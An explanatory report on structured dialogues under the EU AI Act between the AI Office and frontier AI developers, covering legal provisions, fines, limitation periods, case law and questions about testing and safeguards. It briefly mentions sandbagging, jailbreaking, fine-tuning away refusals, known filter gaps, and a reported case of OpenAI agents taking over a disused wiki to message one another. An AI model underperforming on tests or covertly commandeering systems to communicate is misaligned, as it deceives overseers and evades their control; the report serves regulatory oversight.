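# Structured dialogues between regulators and frontier AI developers on internal testing and safeguards

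## What a structured dialogue is and who takes part

A structured dialogue is an organised exchange in which a regulator questions the developer of a very capable AI model about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures for reducing large-scale risks. The term comes from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, questions the provider, which is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

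The seventh paragraph of Article 92, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 92* page in the July 2026 version of the law, allows the AI Office to open a dialogue with a provider before requesting access to its model. The purpose is "to gather more information" on the model's internal testing, internal safeguards against systemic risks, and the provider's other internal procedures and measures for reducing those risks, which outsiders mostly have not seen. The Office may also request access without holding a dialogue first.

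Regulators outside the EU also talk to developers, and the AI Office can do so without using the Act's procedure. These conversations are informal or voluntary exchanges, even when the questions are similar to those in a structured dialogue.

### Why the regulator has to ask

The developer of a frontier model produces and holds most of the evidence about it, partly because testing begins before release. In *Recital 114* of the AI Act, EU lawmakers call on providers to evaluate a model before first placing it on the market, through internal or independent external testing as appropriate. At that point, only the company and any testers it invited have used the model, so the developer has nearly all the results.

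After release, outsiders can try the model only with its safeguards on. If it refuses a user's request for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, the user cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has the knowledge but has learned to refuse. The developer can find out by giving the same request to a version that never went through refusal training.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the makers of such models, lists things a test team may need. They include that unprotected version, the model's chain of thought (the text a model generates while working towards an answer) and numerical readings from inside the network, almost none of which an ordinary customer gets. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

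### Which models and which risks

"Frontier model" is an everyday term. The Brussels Times article *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* describes "frontier AI" as advanced systems at the cutting edge of development, and the term is rarely defined much more precisely. For example, OpenAI's o3 was a frontier model in mid-2025.

The legal category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the definitions behind it. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many applications. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable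 harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

A European Commission question-and-answer page defines systemic risks more plainly, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. The usual example is a model that makes it significantly easier for someone without expert training to produce a biological weapon. The Commission's safety chapter names four risks that every company following it must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

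Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter the category in two ways. The more common way is based on training compute. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single pieces of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A processor that carried out 10^15 of them every second would need a little over 300 years to reach the threshold. In July 2025, the chairs of the safety chapter named Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models subject to the systemic-risk duties.

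The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the provider to argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments too weak.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A model trained with less compute but able to work with great autonomy could qualify this way, since the Commission has written that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A provider can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months if it has new reasons.

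Which models count as "most advanced" changes as the field progresses, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until the European Commission changes it, and that number was still in the law in late July 2026. A year earlier, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Commission's safety chapter had warned about this mismatch. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. That would make dialogues harder, because a regulator can hold a detailed conversation with a dozen companies far more easily than it can discuss hundreds of models.

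### Tests and safeguards

Internal testing is the developer's own measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour and its safeguards. One method is the human uplift study. The developer sets two groups of people the same task, gives one group the model and the other only ordinary tools, and measures how much better the group with the model does.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. A red-teamer might disguise a request for malicious code as a scene in a novel, try several hundred variations, and record how often the model complies. The Act uses the broader term "adversarial testing."

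A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent harm. One example is a filter that checks every request and answer and blocks those about making nerve agents. Another is encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere.

Questions about tests and safeguards tend to overlap. A developer may conclude that its model could help an attacker but that its filters reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That conclusion is sound only if the filters work. The European Commission's safety chapter therefore requires companies to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their judgement depends on it, including against people trying to get round it.

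### What the law already requires of providers

All providers of general-purpose models have some basic duties, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four more for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing;
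2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
3. keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures;
4. ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, although the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce any of the duties until 2 August 2026. Its powers include fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

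The topics of an Article 92 dialogue closely follow the duties in Article 55, so a provider that has met those duties should already have most of the answers on file. If the provider has to start work on an answer, the Office has some reason to suspect that it has not met them fully.

### The AI Office, the scientific panel and the Code of Practice

The AI Office drafts guidance, develops methods for evaluating models and investigates possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, one of which deals with AI safety. The Office has no separate legal identity, and the AI Act's references to it mean the Commission. Under Article 92, the AI Office opens a dialogue and the Commission requests access to a model, but the provider is dealing with the same institution in both cases.

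The European Commission's AI Office is small for this job. It had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds, according to figures that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the European Parliament and that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in that unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A unit of 40 cannot repeat every test that every large developer runs. Asking good questions about those tests takes less work and helps the Office decide which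 ones to examine further, but it leaves the Office relying on answers from the company under scrutiny.

The scientific panel gives the Office some outside expertise. The European Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. By a simple majority, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level or may belong in the systemic-risk category. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) adds that a third of the members can authorise a request for the Commission to demand information from a provider, and that the AI Office may grant or refuse this request. Article 92 does not name the panel as a party to the dialogue. Its members are more likely to matter before the dialogue,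 through an alert that draws attention to a model, or afterwards, since the Commission may appoint them to test it.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. In April 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

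Signatories to the safety chapter write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risk in general. The Model Report applies that framework to one model and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office receives both, while the public gets at most summaries. Because the Office can read these documents before a dialogue with a signatory, it can begin by asking about whatever they leave unclear. With a provider outside the Code, the Office may first have to establish what documents exist.

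### What a structured dialogue is not

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office may open a dialogue before it requests information, access to a model or, under Article 93, corrective measures, so it is easy to mistake the dialogue for the formal step that may follow. A request for information under Article 91 is a formal demand for documents or answers, with a deadline and possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. An evaluation under Article 92 is the AI Office's own testing of a model. Its staff or experts appointed by the Commission carry out the testing with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, and it ends in a reasoned conclusion, which a dialogue need not reach.

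## The legal form of the dialogue under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's three provisions on structured dialogues, in Articles 91, 92 and 93, date from 2024. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the amendments set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change these provisions or the article on fines for model providers.

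### The three provisions

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act obliges a provider to keep, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A structured dialogue may precede the request. In the European Commission's published text, the provision on this dialogue is a single sentence that lists no topics, so the dialogue can presumably cover whatever the request could, including matters far from systemic risk, such as a copyright policy. It can also involve any provider of a general-purpose model, not only frontier developers.

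Article 92 concerns the model itself. Of the three dialogues, the one before a request for access is the only one whose topics the Act specifies.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the general duties of model providers and require non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. It may also request that the provider reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may hold a dialogue with the provider before requesting any of these measures. This is the only dialogue under the Act in which a provider can offer commitments for the Commission to make binding.

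| Dialogue | Subjects named in the Act | Power behind it | Ground for a fine if the provider defies that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 91(2) | None | Request for documents or information | Article 101(1)(b) |
| Article 92(7) | Internal testing, safeguards, other risk-reducing measures | Request for access to the model | Article 101(1)(d) |
| Article 93(2) | None, though commitments on systemic risk may come up | Request for corrective measures | Article 101(1)(c) |

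Only the AI Office can open a structured dialogue. A provider may ask for a meeting, but it counts as a structured dialogue only if the Office initiates it as one. Recital 31 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, so national authorities cannot open a structured dialogue about one.

The omnibus also created a fourth dialogue, in a new Article 75c, for AI systems. A system is a finished product such as a chatbot, and the AI Office generally supervises it when the same company or group also developed the model it runs on. A company could therefore face one dialogue about its model and another, under far more detailed rules, about its chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page lists powers to enter premises, copy records and order a company to retain documents. Articles 91 to 93, which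 cover models, contain no equivalent. The Commission's procedural rules for systems were still a draft in November 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

### The order of the powers

If the AI Office and the Commission used every power over a model in turn, the sequence would be:

1. The AI Office holds an Article 91 dialogue.
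2. The Commission sends a request for information.
3. The AI Office holds an Article 92 dialogue.
4. The AI Office consults the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and evaluates the model, for which the Commission requests access.
5. The AI Office holds an Article 93 dialogue.
6. The Commission requests corrective measures.
7. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings, hears the provider and imposes a fine.

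The Office never has to hold a dialogue, but it must sometimes request information before evaluating a model. It can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 has proved insufficient. It can investigate systemic risks at EU level without an earlier request, according to the European Commission's text of Article 92. Lawfare describes an alert from the scientific panel as the trigger for such an investigation, but the Act's wording is "in particular following a qualified alert", so the Office can act without one.

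It is unclear whether answers given in an Article 91 dialogue count as information gathered under that article, though the dialogue's inclusion there suggests that they do. If so, the AI Office could move from an unsatisfactory dialogue to a compliance evaluation without sending a request for information. A cautious Office would still send one first, because the provider could otherwise contest the demand for access by arguing that the dialogue didn't count.

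The Commission can request that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for the harsher step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It requires only that this step be "necessary and appropriate".

If a provider has breached its duties, the Commission can also open proceedings that may lead to a fine without first requesting information or measures, but it can't skip the preliminary findings and the hearing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets procedural rules for evaluations and fines, and gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after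 the Commission's powers over models began to apply.

Article 5(2) of the Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to use its powers over models before it opens proceedings. A provider can therefore go through a dialogue, a request for information and an evaluation with no formal case against it. During that time it has no right to see the Commission's file, because Article 8 grants access only after the preliminary findings.

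In urgent cases, Article 5(3) of the draft allows the Commission to order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. The article does not require a dialogue first. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, argued in its response to the draft, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), that EU law grants this power only for AI systems and that the Commission was exceeding the Act. Uuk (2026) took the opposite view in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Uuk called the power indispensable because failures in a model can spread quickly to the products built on it, and wanted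 it to remain available after proceedings open.

The Commission kept the power as drafted. CCIA Europe's objection is serious because an implementing regulation cannot add to the law it implements. The Commission based the regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which cover arrangements for evaluations and for fine proceedings, and neither mentions interim measures. A provider facing an urgent ban would probably raise this in court.

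The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice, with formal powers available where these are not sufficient. The Office began holding such conversations in August 2025. Those before 2 August 2026 were informal because Articles 91 to 93 did not yet apply. The preference for dialogue is a policy that the Office can change, and providers cannot rely on it in court.

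### What the rules leave open

All three provisions use the word "may", so the AI Office can choose whether to hold a dialogue, and the provider has no right to one. A provider that receives a request for information without warning therefore can't object that nobody spoke to it first. However, Article 94 of the Act extends to model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance. These include a chance to be heard before an adverse measure, normally with at least ten working days to respond, even if there was no earlier dialogue.

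Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets an agenda or deadline for a structured dialogue, requires minutes, or specifies who attends. A provider cannot tell from either text whether it will see the questions in advance, whether it should send engineers or lawyers, or whether it may bring the outside firm that tested its model. The Act is more specific about requests for information, which must state what the Commission wants and by when. Lawyers may answer these requests for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they supply.

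There is no set format for a dialogue, even though it may determine whether there are ever any preliminary findings. A provider that later answers preliminary findings must keep to 50 pages, in a common font of at least 12 points, with margins of at least 2.5 centimetres and no more than 4,700 characters on a page.

The Commission's mandate may partly explain why it did not regulate these dialogues. Articles 92(6) and 101(6) authorised it to write rules on evaluations and fine proceedings, and dialogues before a request for information or a corrective measure are arguably neither. The Commission could perhaps have regulated the dialogue before an access request, which is closely tied to an evaluation. In its response to the draft, CCIA Europe asked for longer deadlines, narrower access to models and a say in the choice of experts, but made no proposal on how to run a dialogue.

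The general rules on time limits in Article 13 probably still apply. When the Commission sets a time limit under the Act, it must consider the interests of everyone concerned, and it may extend the limit if the provider gives good reasons before it expires. If the AI Office gave a provider ten days to prepare for a dialogue, for example, the provider could ask for more time.

The lack of procedure has advantages for both parties. An official who doesn't understand a test result can ask the engineer who ran the test and may get an answer the same afternoon. But if they later disagree about what the engineer said, there may be no agreed record to settle it.

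### Fines for refusals and false answers

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds on which the Commission can fine a model provider, none of which mentions a structured dialogue. Each ground requires that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

Ground (a) is that the provider "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation". This would cover a refusal to take part in a dialogue only if some provision required participation, and Articles 91 to 93 do not. The best candidate is Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission "as necessary" when it exercises its powers. The AI Office could argue that opening a dialogue is one of those powers and that a flat refusal is a failure to cooperate. The provider would reply that its cooperation was not necessary, since the Commission could have sent a binding request the same day. The provider's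 argument seems stronger, at least for a single refusal, but a long pattern of ignored letters would be harder to defend.

Under ground (b), a provider can be fined for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. Declining a dialogue is not such a failure, because an invitation is not a request under that article. A provider can also be fined under ground (b) if it "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". These words are not expressly tied to a request so, read literally, they cover a false answer in a dialogue.

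The omnibus gives this reading some support. For AI systems, Article 75c allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information "in reply to a request". Lawmakers stated that limit explicitly in 2026, but Article 101 doesn't include it.

Several points also count against this view. The words about false information directly follow the words about Article 91 requests in the same sentence, and the Commission's non-binding summary of the article describes the offence as failing to provide "requested information" properly. A request must warn the provider of the fines for a bad answer, but no rule requires such a warning in a dialogue. The rules for AI systems explicitly cover voluntary replies and require the AI Office to tell the company that it need not answer, that any answer must be correct, and what fine it risks. Courts also tend to read penal provisions narrowly.

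The Commission would find it particularly hard to fine a provider for an "incomplete" answer if nobody had specified what a complete one should contain. Its strongest case would be a deliberately false figure in a document it received from the provider. For example, a fine is at least plausible if a provider reported that its filters had blocked 99 percent of the attacks in a test, knowing that the true figure was 80 percent. A vague oral answer about the same test would be a much weaker basis for a fine.

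Ground (c), failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, and ground (d), failing to give access for an evaluation, don't apply to a dialogue.

The AI Office can largely avoid the uncertainty if the Commission follows the dialogue with a request for information that repeats the important questions. If the provider repeats a false answer, ground (b) clearly applies. Under Article 6(2) of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can also reopen closed proceedings if it closed them on the basis of incorrect or misleading information, and the article doesn't limit this to information from a formal request.

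The Commission also has no clear way to impose daily penalties on a provider that stalls. Both Article 101 and the Implementing Regulation mention periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies. Uuk pointed out that neither text set out the grounds, the procedure or the maximum amount, and recommended that the Commission add them, but the final regulation did not. The omnibus has full rules on such payments for AI systems, with a maximum of 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day.

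### How an invitation restarts the clock

The Implementing Regulation mentions structured dialogues once, in Article 10, which gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. The five years start when the conduct takes place or, if it continues, when it stops. Certain actions by the Commission interrupt this period and restart the five years. Article 10(3)(c) lists "invitations to a structured dialogue" among these actions, alongside requests for information, requests for access to a model and the opening of proceedings.

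Suppose a provider fails to test a model properly and the failure ends on 1 September 2026. Without any interruption, the Commission's five-year limitation period ends on 1 September 2031. If, on 1 March 2028, the AI Office invites the provider to a structured dialogue about that failure, a new five-year period begins and the Commission has until 1 March 2033, which is 18 months longer.

The Office can't keep restarting the period forever. It must end within twice its normal length, which in this example means by 1 September 2036. A further invitation on 1 February 2033 would start a new five-year period running to February 2038, but the outer limit would end it in September 2036. Only litigation extends that limit. The period stops running while the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the outer limit is extended by the same amount, so a two-year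 case would move it to 1 September 2038. All these dates may shift slightly because periods begin on the next working day.

The limitation period restarts when the AI Office invites a provider to a dialogue, whether or not the provider accepts, so the AI Office can gain the extra time by sending a letter. For many safety duties, the period may not have started because the breach is still continuing. For example, a failure to protect a model's weights continues for as long as the protection remains inadequate.

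PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that invitations already had this effect in the March 2026 draft. CCIA Europe wanted an interruption to pause the period rather than restart it. In the example, the 18 months that had already passed would then still have counted, and the expiry date would have moved only by the length of the pause. The association also wanted an exhaustive list of actions that interrupt the period. Uuk welcomed the draft rules because they give the Commission time for complex investigations. The rules resemble those in EU competition law and the EU's laws on digital platforms.

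Under the final text, "any action" for the purpose of an investigation or proceedings still interrupts and restarts the limitation period, and the listed actions remain only examples. An informal exchange might therefore restart the period if the AI Office held it to investigate conduct for which the Commission can impose a fine. A general conversation about a forthcoming model probably would not.

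This is a problem for invitations because the action must relate to the conduct in question, but no rule requires an invitation to describe any conduct. If the AI Office invites a provider to discuss "safeguards" and the Commission fines it six years later for poor testing, the provider may argue that the invitation never concerned testing and that the time limit has expired. The Office can protect itself by naming the suspected breach in the invitation, but this makes the conversation less relaxed.

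### Documents that providers volunteer

A provider is likely to bring documents to a dialogue, such as test results or slides about its filters. Under Article 9(2) of the Implementing Regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings accepts that the Commission may show them to others through access to the file. The Commission grants this access to the company that has received preliminary findings, with protections for business secrets.

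When that company is the provider itself, the rule has little effect, because the provider already has the documents. The rule matters more when the documents are used in a case against another company. For example, a provider might explain in a dialogue that a weakness in its model also affects a competitor's, and hand over the tests that demonstrate it. If the Commission later brings a case against the competitor, the competitor's outside lawyers and experts may get to read them.

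Article 9(2) may not cover every document from a dialogue. The English text applies to documents that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened pursuant to Article 5(1)", and a dialogue normally takes place before any proceedings open. On a strict reading, the rule would not cover slides from a dialogue in March if proceedings opened in November. The Swedish text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces is looser and covers documents obtained "in connection with" proceedings. All language versions of EU law are equally authentic, so a court would have to reconcile them by looking at the purpose of the rule. Until a court does so, a provider would be wise to assume that anything it hands over may end up in a case file, and to mark its business secrets.

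### Whether the Commission must record the meetings

The closest precedents are in competition law, which the Commission also enforces and which has similar rules on requests for information, fines and access to the file. No court appears to have applied the cases below to the AI Act, so they are relevant only by analogy.

While investigating the chipmaker Intel, Commission officials met a senior executive of Dell, one of Intel's customers. The Commission treated the meeting as informal and kept only an internal note. In *Intel* (C-413/14 P, 2017), the Court of Justice rejected the distinction between formal and informal interviews. It held that if the Commission interviews someone to collect information about the subject of an investigation, it must record the interview, in whatever form it chooses. Intel gained nothing from this point because it couldn't show that a proper record would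 have helped its defence.

In 2022, the General Court annulled a fine of about €997 million on the chipmaker Qualcomm (*Qualcomm*, T-235/18), partly because the Commission had not properly recorded meetings and calls with other companies. A year later, in *Casino* (C-690/20 P), the Court of Justice held that the duty to record interviews also applies before the Commission opens a formal investigation. This makes the precedents more relevant to structured dialogues, which usually take place at that stage.

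The analogy is still imperfect, because the duty to record comes from specific competition rules on interviews, and the AI Act has no such rules for models. The interviews in these cases were also with third parties. Intel did not attend the interview with Dell's executive, and without a record it could not find out whether the executive had told officials anything in its favour. A provider attends its own structured dialogue and can take notes.

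The Commission therefore probably has no general duty to record a dialogue with a provider about that provider's own model. This changes if one provider's staff describe another company's model and the Commission later brings a case against that company, which would then be in much the same position as Intel. The accused company could invoke the right of access to its file under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Commission cites in the preamble to the Implementing Regulation. But it might not be able to see the officials' own notes, because Article 8(5) excludes internal Commission documents from access.

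Even without a duty to keep a record of a dialogue, the Commission has a practical reason to keep one. If it wants to base a fine on something an engineer told officials in the dialogue, it will have to prove what the engineer said.

### Self-incrimination

*Orkem* (Case 374/87, 1989) is the leading case on how far a company can refuse to incriminate itself. The Commission had ordered a French chemicals company to answer questions about a suspected cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company has no general right to silence. It must answer factual questions and hand over existing documents, even if these help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force it to give answers that would amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission must prove that itself.

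The privilege protects against compulsion, and a structured dialogue involves none, because a provider can decline to answer a question. If the provider makes an admission in its answer, nothing in Articles 91 to 93 prevents the Commission from using it later.

*Orkem* becomes relevant once the Commission sends a request for information, because a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. If a court applied the case to the AI Act, the Commission could ask factual questions, such as when the company first saw its model give usable instructions for making a nerve agent and which managers knew before release. It could not require the company to explain why it released the model without the risk assessment that Article 55 requires, because any direct answer would admit the breach.

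This protection is fairly weak for a frontier developer. Much of the evidence is already written down in records of adversarial testing and in Model Reports, and the Commission can request all of it, even if it is incriminating. A provider that had kept few records could withhold more by staying silent, but its failure to keep them could itself breach Article 55.

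## What a regulator asks about tests, safeguards and procedures

Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice lists questions for a structured dialogue. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler sees some signs in these requests of what the Office expects from providers.

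When officials question a company that has signed the *Code of Practice* (2025), they can begin with three kinds of document: the Safety and Security Framework, the Model Report and any reports of serious incidents. The Code specifies what each must contain and when it is due. The Commission also looks to the Code when it assesses companies that haven't signed, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Those companies can therefore expect similar questions.

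### The documents on the table

| Document | When it is due | Updates | What the signatory may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Final within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release; with the AI Office five business days later | Reviewed at least every 12 months | Nothing |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Only what national security law obliges it to redact, though smaller companies may give less detail |
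| Serious-incident report | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | Every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days | What other EU law obliges it to redact, and facts it does not have yet |

In the Framework, the signatory defines measurable tiers for most risks, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. For example, a company might decide that a model reaches its second biological tier once it can guide a biology graduate through work that normally takes specialist training. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model, and the company has to estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier it has reached. If a company expected to reach a tier in 2028 but got there in 2026, officials can later ask whether the safeguards it planned for 2028 exist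 yet.

The yearly review of the Framework covers any times the company didn't follow it, and why. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office the updated Framework with a list of changes, but not the review itself, so an official who wants the account of past lapses has to ask for it.

The Model Report is more useful in a dialogue about a particular model. In it, the company argues that the risks are acceptable, and states the safety margin it used and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The company includes all test results relevant to systemic risk, with the scoring method and any human scores for comparison. For each relevant test, it provides at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. It also describes every safeguard and its limitations, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six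 months.

A company that uses the 15-day extension must still send, without delay, its reasons for going ahead with the release. The AI Office could therefore receive the company's conclusion on the day of release but wait three weeks for the test results behind it.

A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of its tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, but the AI Office receives them only if it asks. The signatory must also keep track of its key decisions about risk, but need not compile them until the Office asks. An official would do well to request the original minutes and messages, since a summary written for the request may make a decision look tidier than it was.

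Incident reports have the tightest deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the company's response. The signatory can report the root cause later, including the inputs that led to the harm and any safeguard that failed. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

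An incident that causes no measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out this gap in a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI did file a report, and a Commission spokesperson said that companies must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures" they plan. A dialogue is a good place for a regulator to press for that precision by asking who will make the change, by when, and which test will show that it worked.

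### Questions about internal testing

On testing, most of what an official needs to know comes down to five questions:

- Which version of the model did you test, and how does it differ from the versions that customers use?
- What tools, computing budget and time did the testers have?
- Who were the testers, and whom do they report to?
- Which result would have delayed the release, and when did you write that down?
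- Why did you stop testing when you did?

The version matters because a company often keeps training a model after testing it, so a test from April may not describe the model that customers get in June. Under the Code, "the model" includes its most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. GovAI found that biological tests have largely focused on the standard public version, while companies pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which selected customers may get different access. An official could therefore ask for a list of every version that anyone outside the company can use, with the date each was last fully tested.

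The question about tools and effort is about elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. A model that fails a hacking task on its first try might succeed on its fiftieth, or once it can run code. The Code requires testers to use at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse the model, and to give the model the tools it will have in real products. They must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it can. A low score may just reflect weak elicitation, so the official should ask how much the score rose when the testers tried harder.

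Refusals can also make scores misleading. Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks and completes 40, fails 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 40 percent if the company counts refusals as failures, 57 percent if it leaves them out, and 70 percent if it counts them as successes. If the danger threshold is 50 percent, the model crosses it under the second and third rules but not the first. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. That rule makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it will sometimes attribute abilities to the model that it doesn't have.

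The Code requires companies to use independent outside testers as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified testers and failed to appoint any. Independent testers are those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Signatories must describe the access and resources the outside testers had, or arrange for the testers to tell the AI Office directly. Hearing from the testers is better for the AI Office because a company might say it gave "full access" when the testers found their access rather limited.

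A threshold is much less useful if the company chose it after seeing the results. A regulator can check this fairly easily because the versions of the Framework are dated and list their changes. Finding out why testing stopped is harder. A team may stop because more effort no longer raises the score or because the release date has arrived, and the two can look identical in a report. A graph of the score against the number of attempts helps, because if the score was still rising when the team stopped, the final score is probably too low.

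All of this is easier with one company than across several. GovAI found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological tests, so a score of 60 percent at one company can mean something different at another. If the AI Office asks each company for the same few details, it can at least tell which results it can compare.

### Questions about safeguards

A safeguard usually protects against only some harms. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents can hinder a paying customer who wants to make one, but it doesn't prevent theft of the model's weights. Preventing theft takes other safeguards, such as encryption, which don't limit what customers can ask. It therefore helps if the regulator goes through the risks one at a time and asks which safeguards address each. The company should already have much of this in writing, since the Model Report has to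 compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its most capable.

A regulator would next want to know how hard anyone tried to break the safeguard, including whether the attackers understood how it works, how long they had, and whether they could keep changing their approach. The Code names two kinds of attack that a safeguard should withstand, jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Jailbreaking means wording requests so that the model or its filters let them through, and fine-tuning means training the model a little further to remove its refusals.

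Every safeguard misses something, and the company has to describe the limitations it knows of. Typical gaps include less common languages, text hidden in images, and dangerous tasks that a user splits into innocent-looking pieces across several conversations. Some gaps are commercial, such as a filter that covers the company's own chatbot but not the version the company supplies to business customers.

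Companies often respond that several safeguards overlap, so a request that gets past one will meet another. This can be a good argument, but it is easy to overstate how much protection the overlap adds. If two filters each miss 1 percent of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But if the company trained both filters on the same examples, they may miss nearly the same requests, making the pair hardly better than one filter. The official should ask how many harmful requests get past both filters when they are tested together.

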